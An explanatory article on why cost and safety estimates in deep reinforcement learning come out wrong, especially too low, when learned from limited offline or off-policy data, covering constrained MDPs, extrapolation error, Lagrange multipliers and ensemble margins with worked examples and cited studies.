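# Why limited offline and off-policy data make safety estimates unreliable in deep reinforcement learning

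## How a safety estimate is learned from recorded experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and other networks usually estimate how well those actions will turn out. Most early successes came in games and simulators, where a bad action hurts nobody. With robots, vehicles or medical treatment, a bad action can do harm, so researchers add a second number, the safety cost, to measure it.

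Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep this cost within bounds. Much of it relies on predicting how much cost will follow if the agent takes a given action. A network learns to make this prediction from recorded experience, which often includes the least data on the most dangerous situations because whoever produced it was avoiding them.

### A robot among hazards

The Point robot in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated test environments, is a convenient example. It moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the Goal task, in which the robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it can, and a new goal appears as soon as it reaches the old one. Hazards are scattered over the plane. *AutoCost* (2023) describes them as dangerous but non-physical areas,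 so the robot can drive through them but incurs a cost for doing so.

The *state* s is the information used to choose an action, here the robot's own motion and its distances to the goal and the hazards. The *action* a is a pair of numbers, one for driving and one for turning. A *policy* π is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *reward* r is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal. The *safety cost* c is 1 for a step spent in a hazard and 0 otherwise.

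A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards and costs by multiplying them by γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as about 0.61 if it comes 50 steps from now, and about 0.05 if it comes 300 steps from now.

With these pieces the task becomes a constrained problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. This set-up is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, and defines the solution as the policy with the highest reward among those that respect every limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray,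 Achiam and Amodei, described the framework as the de facto standard and proposed that research on safe exploration adopt it.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, with a limit of 5 per 1,000 steps. This limit applies to the undiscounted total. Five violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps have a discounted total of only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, so anyone comparing a learned, discounted estimate with such a limit has to put both on the same scale first.

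Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision may not make an agent safe. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money per trip and pays a fine per crash. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is the best policy despite the fines. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training: too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. A limit on average harm lets the designer state the acceptable amount directly, but, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, it does not prohibit individual violations.

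### The Bellman update

To respect the limit, an algorithm must estimate the long-run cost of an action. The *cost value* Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of costs if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. A network that estimates this value is called a *cost critic*.

One could estimate Q_c by running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the totals. That takes a great many runs, and the answer holds only for the policy that made them. The usual method needs only single steps. A record of one step, a *transition*, holds the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s'. From it the algorithm computes a target,

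c + γQ_c(s', a')

and adjusts the network so that Q_c(s, a) moves towards it. This is the *Bellman update*. Suppose the robot drove forward, incurred no cost and arrived in s', where the network's estimate for the next action is 4. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. If the network's present value for (s, a) is 2, training pushes it up. Over many such updates a cost incurred in a hazard spreads backwards to the states and actions that lead there.

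Training an estimate on another estimate in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recall the standard result that if the exact update is applied repeatedly to every state and action, the values converge to the true ones from any starting point. A neural network trained on a finite sample does not meet that condition, because it gets updates only for the states and actions in the sample and estimates the rest by generalising.

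The most important part of the formula is where a' comes from. The record supplies s, a, c and s', but the policy being trained, called the *target policy*, chooses a', and its choice may not appear anywhere in the data. Suppose the record comes from a human driver who braked every time the robot came close to a hazard, while the target policy, which training has pushed towards reaching goals quickly, accelerates there. The update then needs Q_c(s', accelerate), an estimate that no recorded outcome has ever corrected. This estimate may be badly wrong (researchers call this extrapolation error), and the error carries over into the update's target value even though the recorded cost c is accurate.

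The same thing happens when the policy is updated. In Levine and colleagues' generic algorithm, the policy update takes states from the record but samples new actions from the current policy, and a comment beside that line reads "do not use actions in the buffer!" The new actions are needed because an algorithm that considered only recorded actions could not find out how a different policy would perform, and the goal is to find a better policy than the one in the record.

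### Total cost, probability of failure and feasibility

Expected total cost is one of three quantities called a safety estimate. It suits harms that add up, such as wear or minutes spent above a temperature threshold. If the estimate is too low, training accepts a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit.

Some failures end the matter at once, and then the useful quantity is the probability that one will occur. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a *safety critic* for this purpose. They label a state I(s) = 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped the object it was holding, and 0 otherwise. The target is

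I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γQ_safe(s', a')

so a failed state has the value 1 and any other state takes its value from what comes next. Their algorithm rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. If the estimate is too low, the filter lets through the action that causes the fall. The discount needs watching here as well: at γ = 0.99, a fall that is certain to happen in 50 steps has a value of about 0.61, so the output is not quite a probability in the everyday sense.

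A policy can meet a limit on expected cost but break a limit on the probability of violation, or the reverse. Suppose each step inside a hazard costs 1, with no discounting. One policy enters a hazard for a single step in every run. Another avoids hazards in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps inside one in the remaining run. Both have an average cost of 1 per run, but the chance of a violation is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost function can make an expected-cost limit imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. With the cost used here, the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of violating steps, so limiting that number to 0.01 per run guarantees at most a 1% chance of a violation.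 But this limit would also rule out the second policy, which already meets the 1% requirement.

A state is *feasible* if at least one policy, starting there, avoids every future violation. A robot at full speed just short of a hazard has incurred no cost yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible.

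To compute this, researchers use a function h(s) that is positive when the state violates the constraint and zero or negative when it does not. For the Point robot, h could be the radius of the nearest hazard minus the distance to its centre. The feasibility value is

V_h(s) = the minimum over all policies of the maximum of h along the path from s

or in words, the worst violation still to come under the best policy. The state is feasible exactly when V_h(s) ≤ 0. Since only the worst moment on the path counts, the update replaces the sum in the Bellman target with a maximum. The version that Xue and colleagues use, and also Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, is

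(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s')}

where V_h(s') is the lowest estimate for any action available in s'. So a' is not the target policy's choice in this case. It is whichever action looks safest, and Keswani and colleagues warn that a search over all actions, including ones absent from the data, makes the estimated hazard too low.

A wrong feasibility value makes the policy pursue the wrong objective. Keswani and colleagues train the policy to maximize reward in states that the estimate classes as feasible and to minimize the violation in all other states. If the estimate wrongly classes a state as feasible, a robot that can no longer avoid a violation would keep moving toward the goal when it should be braking as hard as it can.

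Their choice of h also shows how discounting can make the method misclassify unsafe states. They set h to −1 in a state without cost and to 25 in a state with cost. With γ = 0.99, the update gives a state k steps before an unavoidable violation the value 26 × 0.99^k − 1. This value drops below zero once k exceeds 324, and the method would then classify the state as feasible. If they had used 1 instead of 25, this would happen at 69 steps. Neither threshold matters much for a robot that needs a few steps to brake, but they might matter for a slow chemical process.

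### Where the data come from

In *on-policy* learning, the policy gathers its own data. The current version acts, the algorithm updates it from the results, and the new version gathers more data. The recorded actions are therefore the ones whose safety the algorithm needs to estimate. Li and colleagues say this is why most safe reinforcement learning methods are on-policy, since each update can act directly on the safety limit, and the policy that must respect the limit in training is the same one that will be tested. The drawback is that on-policy learning constantly needs new experience.

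*Off-policy* learning reuses old experience. The agent stores its transitions in a *replay buffer*, and each update draws a sample from it. The buffer grows during training, often up to a fixed size, after which new entries replace the oldest. Levine and colleagues describe its contents as a mixture of data from every version of the policy so far, and the newest version may act differently from most of them. A single transition can serve in many updates, so the method needs much less new data. The policy also continues to act in the environment, so if it takes an action whose cost the critic underestimated, the true cost enters the buffer.

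*Offline* learning removes that last source of correction, because the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset produced by some *behaviour policy*, perhaps a human operator or an older controller. The algorithm can otherwise be the same. Levine and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, becomes an offline method if one fills the buffer in advance and collects no new samples. They also caution that such conversions do not always work.

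Developers use recorded experience despite its limits because trial and error can do harm and new data are expensive to collect. In OpenAI's example, an untrained robot arm in a factory may flail at random and hit someone standing nearby. In medicine, Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy, but hospitals already hold records of what physicians did and how their patients fared. Collecting new data is expensive because a system that learns to hold a conversation needs live people to talk to, and a household robot would have to practise in many different homes before its skills carried over to a new one.

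Simulators can avoid both problems if they are good enough. Ray and colleagues expected that they often would not be, particularly where people are involved. But precautions taken while recording real experience can limit what the data contain. Xue and colleagues describe robot operators who stop the machine whenever it nears an obstacle, which protects the robot but leaves few or no collisions in the dataset.

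### The Lagrange multiplier

A safety estimate influences the policy through some rule that trades it off against reward. The most common rule uses a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, an adjustable penalty weight that is never negative. The policy update maximises

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

where Q_r is the expected total reward, learned in the same way as Q_c. After each policy update, or every few, the algorithm changes λ by a small step in proportion to the estimated cost minus d. When the estimate is above the limit λ rises, and when it is below the limit λ falls, though never below zero. OpenAI explains this as a collision fine that goes up until the car's crash rate is acceptable.

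Suppose that from some state, a shortcut along the edge of a hazard has a total reward of 12 and a total cost of 6, while a detour has a reward of 9 and a cost of 2. The shortcut scores higher as long as λ is below 0.75. If the cost critic estimates the shortcut's cost as 3 instead of 6, the shortcut scores higher until λ reaches 3, four times the penalty that would have been enough with a correct estimate.

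The multiplier λ can make the cost swing around the limit d even when the cost estimates are right. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the usual update behaves like integral control. It responds to accumulated error, so it reacts late and then overshoots. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes how, once the policy is within the limit, λ shrinks, reward dominates again, and the policy drifts back out. Solving for the best λ exactly at every step doesn't fix this. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy the exact solution jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses d, even with perfect cost estimates. A cost curve that swings around the limit during training is therefore not by itself evidence of a bad critic.

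The penalty depends on which cost the multiplier λ responds to. Yu and colleagues' off-policy version uses the average cost of recent episodes, so real violations raise the penalty. The standard off-policy method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses the cost critic's own estimate, averaged over states from the replay buffer and the actions the current policy would take in them. An offline algorithm has no recent episodes of the target policy to measure. If its critic estimates a cost below the limit d, λ shrinks towards zero, no matter how much harm the policy would cause when run.

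## What missing data do to a value estimate

A cost critic that misestimates the cost of unrecorded actions can remove the penalty that would have prevented them. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this error and calculated its exact size for a simple case. They posted the paper in 2018, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still devotes a section to the problem.

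Extrapolation error, as the paper defines it, comes from a mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the current policy would visit. It enters the Bellman target through the value estimate for the next state s' and the policy's action a'. The paper deals with rewards, but a cost critic uses the same update, so the results also hold for costs. Overestimating a reward draws the policy towards a bad action, while for costs the harmful error is underestimation, which draws the policy towards a dangerous action.

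### Where the error comes from

The most obvious source of error is absent data. If the dataset has nothing close to the next state-action pair (s', a'), the value estimate depends on how the network generalises, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that it may be arbitrarily bad.

A value estimate can be wrong even for a recorded action if the action's outcome is partly random. The algorithm averages over the next states in the data, and in a finite sample their frequencies differ from the true probabilities. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *model bias*.

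They call the remaining source of error *training mismatch*. Training minimises the average squared error over the dataset, so it weights each kind of transition by how often it appears in the data, regardless of how often the current policy would encounter it. Suppose ten transitions out of a million come from the edge of a hazard, and the critic is off by 10 on each. These add 0.001 to the average squared error. An error of only 0.1 on all the other transitions adds about 0.01, ten times as much, so removing the small error would reduce the average more. A policy that spends half its time at the edge of the hazard would therefore often rely on the cost estimates that training had done least to correct.

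Giving more weight to the transitions that the current policy is likely to produce helps with training mismatch, but only if the data contain them, a point that *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a given dataset allows accurate evaluation of only some policies.

### How a network fills the gap

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines how a critic estimates the value of actions that are not in the data. Many critics use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. A network of these units is made of linear pieces, and outside the data the last piece tends to continue in a straight line, so an estimate that was rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. The paper separates unrecorded actions that lie between recorded ones from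 those that lie beyond them all, and finds the second group much harder to estimate because no data constrain the line there.

With a cost critic, a falling trend is the worrying one. Suppose the recorded throttle settings in some state run from 0 to 0.5, and the cost falls slightly as the throttle rises because the robot is leaving a hazard and a quick exit is safer. Extending this trend in a straight line gives full throttle the lowest cost, even if full throttle would carry the robot into the next hazard.

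The same paper measured how far a critic's preferred action can lie from the data. The researchers trained critics on four benchmark datasets, using only recorded actions in the updates, and then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size in a dataset from a hopping robot and 0.81 to 0.84 in the other three, while the critics' preferred actions averaged 0.95 to 0.99. These critics never trained on their own estimates for unrecorded actions, so bootstrapping cannot explain the result, and the way the network generalises was enough to produce it.

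Older methods without neural networks also have this problem. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the best policy alternates between taking a₁ in s₀, for a reward of 1, and a₀ in s₁, for a reward of 0. The dataset contains only the best policy's two transitions. A kernel method estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. Here each action has only one recorded use, so it gets the same value in both states: with γ = 0.99, about 50.3 for a₁ and 49.7 for a₀. Both values are correct for the state in which the action was recorded, but a₁ now has the higher estimate in both states, so the agent also takes it in s₁, where it is the wrong choice.

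### The problem that the data describe

When a table replaces the network, each state-action pair has its own entry, and nothing generalises from one entry to another. This allowed Fujimoto and colleagues to show exactly what an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, which they call a batch, B.

Let N(s, a, s') be the number of times the batch contains a step from s to s' under action a. Define the batch's transition probabilities as

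p_B(s'|s, a) = N(s, a, s') / (total number of recorded steps with s and a)

If the batch contains no example of action a in state s, the total is zero and the formula is undefined. For such pairs, Fujimoto and colleagues add an artificial end state, s_init. The unrecorded action always leads to s_init, and its reward is the value the table held for that pair before training.

These rules define a substitute problem that has the real problem's states and actions but the batch's transitions. Their first theorem is that Q-learning on samples from the batch converges to the optimal values of the substitute problem. This holds because, for a recorded state-action pair, the algorithm draws each next state as often as it occurs in the batch, so the batch frequencies act as the transition probabilities. An unrecorded pair never gets an update, so its entry keeps its initial value, just as if the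 action had ended the episode with that value as the reward.

The size of the error follows from comparing the two problems. Let Q(s, a) be the true expected cost under policy π, let Q_B(s, a) be its cost in the substitute problem, and let ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q_B(s, a). A positive ε means that the estimate is too low. Each value satisfies its own Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s' p(s'|s, a) [c(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

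Q_B(s, a) = Σ_s' p_B(s'|s, a) [c(s, a, s') + γV_B(s')]

where p is the true transition probability, and V(s') and V_B(s') are the averages of Q and Q_B over the actions that π would take in s'. Now replace Q in the first equation's V(s') with Q_B + ε, and subtract the second equation. The result is

ε(s, a) = Σ_s' [p(s'|s, a) − p_B(s'|s, a)] [c(s, a, s') + γV_B(s')] + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s, a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') ε(s', a')

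The first sum is the error made at this step because the batch has the wrong transition probabilities. The second is the error carried back from later steps, weighted by how likely the policy is to reach them. Longer training removes neither part, because Q_B is the value training converges to. Small errors also add up over many steps. If every step contributes an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total at γ = 0.99 is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

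### A dangerous policy with an estimated cost of zero

Suppose a robot starts in state s₀, where its only action has a cost of 0 and leads to s₁. In s₁ it can brake, at a cost of 0, or accelerate, at a cost of 100, and either action ends the episode. The batch includes the step from s₀ to s₁ and braking in s₁, but not accelerating, so the cost estimate for accelerating stays at its initial value of 0. The policy being evaluated accelerates in s₁ a tenth of the time. The cost limit is 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

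The estimated cost at s₀ is

0 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0) = 0

and the true cost is

0 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100) = 9.9

The policy appears to have zero cost, but its true cost is almost twice the limit. In the error formula, accelerating in s₁ has ε = 100, all of it from the first sum. At s₀ the batch has the right transition, so the first sum is zero and the whole error of 0.99 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.9 comes from s₁. A single recording of the robot accelerating in s₁ would correct both estimates, while more recordings of s₀, or of braking in s₁, would not change either one.

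When more steps lead up to s₁, the error spreads to earlier states. If 50 uneventful steps precede s₁, the estimate at the first of them is still about 6 too low, and an auditor who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong with the transitions.

The estimate depends heavily on the initial value. If that value were 50 instead of 0, the estimate for s₀ would be 4.95, and the policy would still pass. In practice the initial value is usually nearer to 0 because, as the 2025 paper on infeasible actions notes, networks start with weights centred on zero and so produce small outputs at first. This makes an unknown action look poor when rewards are positive, but perfectly safe when costs are never negative, because zero is then the best value an action can have. Unlike a table entry, a network's output for an unrecorded action changes during training, but nothing in the data pushes it towards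 100.

### When the estimate is exact

Fujimoto and colleagues also average the size of ε over the states and actions that the policy visits. They show that this average is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the batch has the true transition probabilities for every pair that the policy uses with positive probability. Pairs that the policy never uses don't matter. The condition covers every reward function because an estimate can be right by luck for a particular one. If accelerating in s₁ had happened to carry no penalty, the estimate in the example would have been right, but no one could have known that from the batch.

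In a deterministic world, an action in a given state always has the same result, so one recording is enough to determine its transition probabilities. This gives their second theorem, which states that a policy's estimated value is free of extrapolation error for any reward function exactly when the batch contains every state-action pair the policy visits. They call such a policy *batch-constrained*.

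At least one policy of this kind exists if the start state is in the batch and every recorded step leads either to a true end state or to another state with a recorded action. Complete runs satisfy this. Runs that an operator stops just before a collision may not, because the last state is not a true end state and the batch shows no action from it. If the algorithm treats that state as a true end state, it assigns zero future cost to it.

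As a test of safety, the theorem's condition can be too strict, because one rare unrecorded action violates it even though the resulting error may be tolerable. If the policy in the example accelerated 1% of the time, its true cost at s₀ would be 0.99, well within the limit, though the estimate would still be 0. Meeting the condition also does not show that a policy is safe. It guarantees only that the estimate is accurate, so a dangerous policy will have a high estimated cost.

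Random transitions remove most of this guarantee. The condition on probabilities still holds, but one recording is no longer enough to determine them, and an exact match may take infinitely many. Suppose an action at the edge of a hazard makes the robot slip one time in 100, at a cost of 100, and otherwise has no cost. The true expected cost is 1. A batch with 50 recordings of this action has a 61% chance of containing no slip, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one slip, the estimate is 2. Both errors occur even though the policy never leaves the batch. The estimates would be right on average over many batches, but an offline algorithm has only one, and a rare, severe harm will most likely be missing from it.

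### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues measured how large the error becomes in a neural network, which the tabular results don't show. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a 2015 algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. One DDPG agent produced the data, and a second, with different random initial weights, trained on those data alone. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the second agent's average reward over ten episodes. To check its value estimates, they took 100 recorded states and actions, ran the agent from each to the end of the episode and added up the discounted rewards.

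In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise in its actions (a Gaussian of scale 0.5, where actions range from −1 to 1). The second agent then learned from all million transitions. The noise and long training gave the dataset a wide variety of states and actions, so coverage should have been best in this experiment. The second agent still performed much worse than the first, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

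For the *imitation* experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents, kept the five best as experts and had each of these record a million transitions. The second agent failed to learn, even though its data came from an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic had assigned them high values, and the value estimates diverged quickly.

In the *concurrent* experiment, both agents trained side by side for a million steps. The first agent acted, with the standard noise of scale 0.1, and both learned from a buffer of its transitions. The second agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's remained very stable.

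Fujimoto and colleagues called this their most surprising result because it has so few possible explanations. In the imitation experiment, the narrowness of expert data could explain the failure. Here the two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same incoming data, and one of them learned to hop, so the dataset was good enough for at least one agent to learn from. The agents differed in their random starting points and in that only one of them chose the actions.

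Fujimoto and colleagues explain that even the difference between two untrained policies causes enough extrapolation error to ruin the second agent's performance. The first agent tries the actions it overestimates, and the results correct its estimates. They point out that extrapolation error can even help such an agent by encouraging exploration. The second agent overestimates other actions, which the first agent has no particular reason to try, so the buffer may never contain the results that would correct the mistake. A dataset can therefore be adequate for the policy that produced it but inadequate for another, which matters once replay mixes data from many policies.

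DDPG did learn offline on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour. These tasks have so few states and actions that random behaviour covers them well enough. The failures on Hopper are therefore evidence about missing data, not proof that DDPG can never learn offline. None of these tests included a safety cost.

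Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found the same failure in nine Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. For each game, one partly trained agent recorded 10 million transitions, choosing a fifth of its actions at random in 80% of episodes to add variety. The best of three standard off-policy algorithms generally scored below this noisy agent. Drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates, and for one method the estimates diverged downwards, so the error does not always have the same sign. The paper contrasts this with an earlier finding by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi that standard algorithms could do well with 50 million transitions from an agent's entire training history. Those data were much more varied because they came from a long series of changing policies.

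### The same error in newer methods

These experiments used plain DDPG, which is no longer a standard choice for learning from a fixed dataset. Newer methods constrain the policy or the critic. The first of these, BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in the same 2019 paper, keeps the policy's actions close to recorded ones. The error is now smaller but still easy to measure.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in the critic's value estimates for three methods. They ran episodes from 1,000 randomly selected states and compared the critic's estimate with the discounted reward the agent collected. TD3BC keeps the policy near the recorded actions, and CQL lowers the estimated values of unrecorded ones. TD3PA, the paper's own variant of TD3BC, computes its targets with actions on which two critics disagree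 less. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze.

| Dataset | Error of TD3BC | Error of CQL | Error of TD3PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 132.85 | 36.24 | 17.45 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 341.42 | 32.76 | 16.43 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 149.80 | 31.17 | 15.76 |
| AntMaze, small maze | 86.42 | 54.59 | 54.23 |
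| AntMaze, medium maze | 110.08 | 86.08 | 79.42 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 110.89 | 65.79 | 64.32 |

The errors are in units of discounted reward, so they can be compared between methods within a row but not between tasks. In the HalfCheetah rows, TD3PA's error is roughly 87 to 95% lower than TD3BC's. In the mazes, its error is only slightly lower than CQL's.

Comparing the same agents' scores with their errors is more revealing for safety, because it shows that a good score is weak evidence that the value estimates are accurate. On the medium HalfCheetah data, TD3BC scored 48.3 and TD3PA 46.4, although TD3BC's error was more than seven times as large. On the medium-expert data, they scored 90.7 and 92.1, with errors of 341 and 16. In the large maze, CQL and TD3PA had almost the same error but scored 15.8 and 65.2.

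*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why a cost critic needs more accurate values than a reward critic. A reward critic can get every value wrong without doing harm, as long as it ranks the actions correctly, because the policy only uses the values to pick the best action. A cost critic must also estimate the cost itself accurately, since the algorithm compares that estimate with a fixed limit. If a critic estimates every cost 20 too low, it still ranks all actions correctly, but the algorithm may accept a policy whose true cost is 24 against a limit of 5, because the estimated cost is 4. Most offline benchmarks report reward scores, where this kind of error can go unnoticed for years.

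Too strong a correction can also make value estimates less accurate. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that pulls the critic's estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy, with an adjustable strength. On two datasets from a simulated walking robot, the gap between estimated and actual return was large without the correction and shrank as the correction grew stronger. Past a certain strength the gap widened again, which the paper attributes to underestimation. The best strength for performance differed between datasets, and finding it required running the policies in the simulator, which is impossible for someone with only a fixed dataset of real accidents and near misses.

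Missing data may not account for the whole gap in such measurements. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained Q-learning on datasets that covered states and actions uniformly, which made missing data an unlikely cause of error, and compared the estimates with the true values. It still found evidence that errors accumulate through bootstrapping, particularly in long tasks. So although better coverage would reduce the errors in the table, Zhang and colleagues' measurements cannot show by how much.

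Fewer studies measure cost estimates directly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of two established safe-learning algorithms with true discounted costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Both algorithms collect fresh data throughout training, so a fixed dataset cannot be the cause of the underestimation.

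## Why learned costs come out too low

Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation they measured to the way a policy uses cost estimates. Even if a cost critic's errors average out to zero for every action, a policy that minimizes estimated cost will tend to choose actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, so the estimates for the chosen actions will be too low on average.

### The lowest of ten estimates

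The proof is short. Let Q_c(s, a) be the true cost of an action and Q̂_c(s, a) the critic's estimate, which is right on average. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for any one action b, so its average can't be higher than b's true cost. This holds for every b, including the action that really is cheapest:

E[min_a Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a)

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same inequality, which goes back to 1993 work by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. The inequality is reversed for rewards, because a policy that seeks high reward picks actions whose reward the critic has overestimated.

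Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions that each have a true cost of 10, and the cost limit is 8, so none of them is acceptable. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below 8. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 6.9 on average, and it falls below the limit 82% of the time. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate will therefore usually appear safe.

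The bias grows with the number of actions. The lowest estimate averages 8.9 with two such actions and 5.0 with a hundred. A robot that can set its throttle to any value has infinitely many actions, but they count as far fewer independent estimates because a network's errors for similar actions tend to be similar. The bias also depends on the true costs. If one action cost 10 and the other nine cost 20, the lowest estimate would nearly always belong to the first action and would average very close to 10. The bias is therefore largest where many actions have similar costs and the critic is noisy. Wu and colleagues expect it to be worse in off-policy learning, where the mismatch between the data and the current policy adds to the critic's errors.

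### How the shortfall spreads

Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. If the lowest estimate in the next state is 3.1 too low, the Bellman target for the current state is about 3 too low. If the same selection happens at each of the next ten steps, with fresh errors, the estimate for the starting state is about 29 too low.

These errors can push an estimate below zero, even though a sum of non-negative costs cannot be negative. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a cost critic that fell to about −800 in a task where the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the agent's reward collapsed. The paper attributes this drop in the estimate to the policy minimising λQ_c with no lower limit on the estimate. Its remedy is to forbid negative estimates, but non-negative estimates can still be too low.

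How strongly training selects for low cost estimates depends on the algorithm. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes a safety critic whose target uses the lowest estimate over all possible next actions, so every critic update selects for low estimates. Most Lagrangian methods use the policy's own next action in the target, and the selection comes from the policy update, which moves the policy towards actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c. When the penalty weight λ is zero, the policy update doesn't depend on Q_c, so it doesn't favour actions with underestimated costs.

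In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a hopping robot with a speed limit, holding λ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and compared the estimated costs with the true ones. The estimates could be too high or too low, depending on λ. The researchers tried using the lower, the higher and the average of two cost critics' estimates, and concluded that no single rule works throughout training, because λ keeps changing.

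Their own method trains several cost critics and drops some of the lowest or highest estimates before averaging the rest. It decides how many to drop by comparing the estimates with costs measured in test runs. They prove that dropping more of the low estimates always raises the average in a simplified setting where all actions have equal true values. The experiment suggests that underestimation is less universal than the inequality implies. But Gao and colleagues point out that estimates are pushed down most strongly while the policy is violating its limit, because that is when the updates try to reduce cost.

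### A margin for uncertainty

One remedy is to raise each estimate by a margin that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. In the ten-action example, adding two standard deviations raises every estimate by 4. The lowest estimate then averages about 10.9, so the limit of 8 usually blocks all ten actions.

The margin also blocks some safe actions. An action with a true cost of 5 gets an average score of 9, so the robot would usually reject it although its cost is well within the limit. In effect, the margin lowers the limit from 8 to 4. If every action that makes progress costs between 4 and 8, the robot may do nothing useful.

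The size of the error is unknown in practice, so researchers estimate it by training several critics, called an *ensemble*, and measuring how much they disagree. This works only if the critics make different mistakes. They usually learn from the same data, and where those data contain no example of a dangerous action, the critics may all extend the same trend or all stay near the same initial value. Suppose their errors have a standard deviation of 2, but most of each error is shared, so the standard deviation between critics is only 0.5. Adding two of the ensemble's standard deviations to the estimated cost then raises it by 1 instead of 4. The lowest score averages about 7.9, just under the limit, and a dangerous action passes about half the time. Training more critics of the same kind would not help, because averaging cannot remove an error that they all share.

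### Why the lower of two critics is the wrong guard

Many off-policy algorithms train two critics to guard against overestimating rewards. TD3 and SAC, two common examples, use the lower of the two estimates in the Bellman target (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023, *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This can make rewards look too low, but that error is less harmful because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the mistake. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced the lower estimate in SAC with the average or the higher one and found that the value estimates rose.

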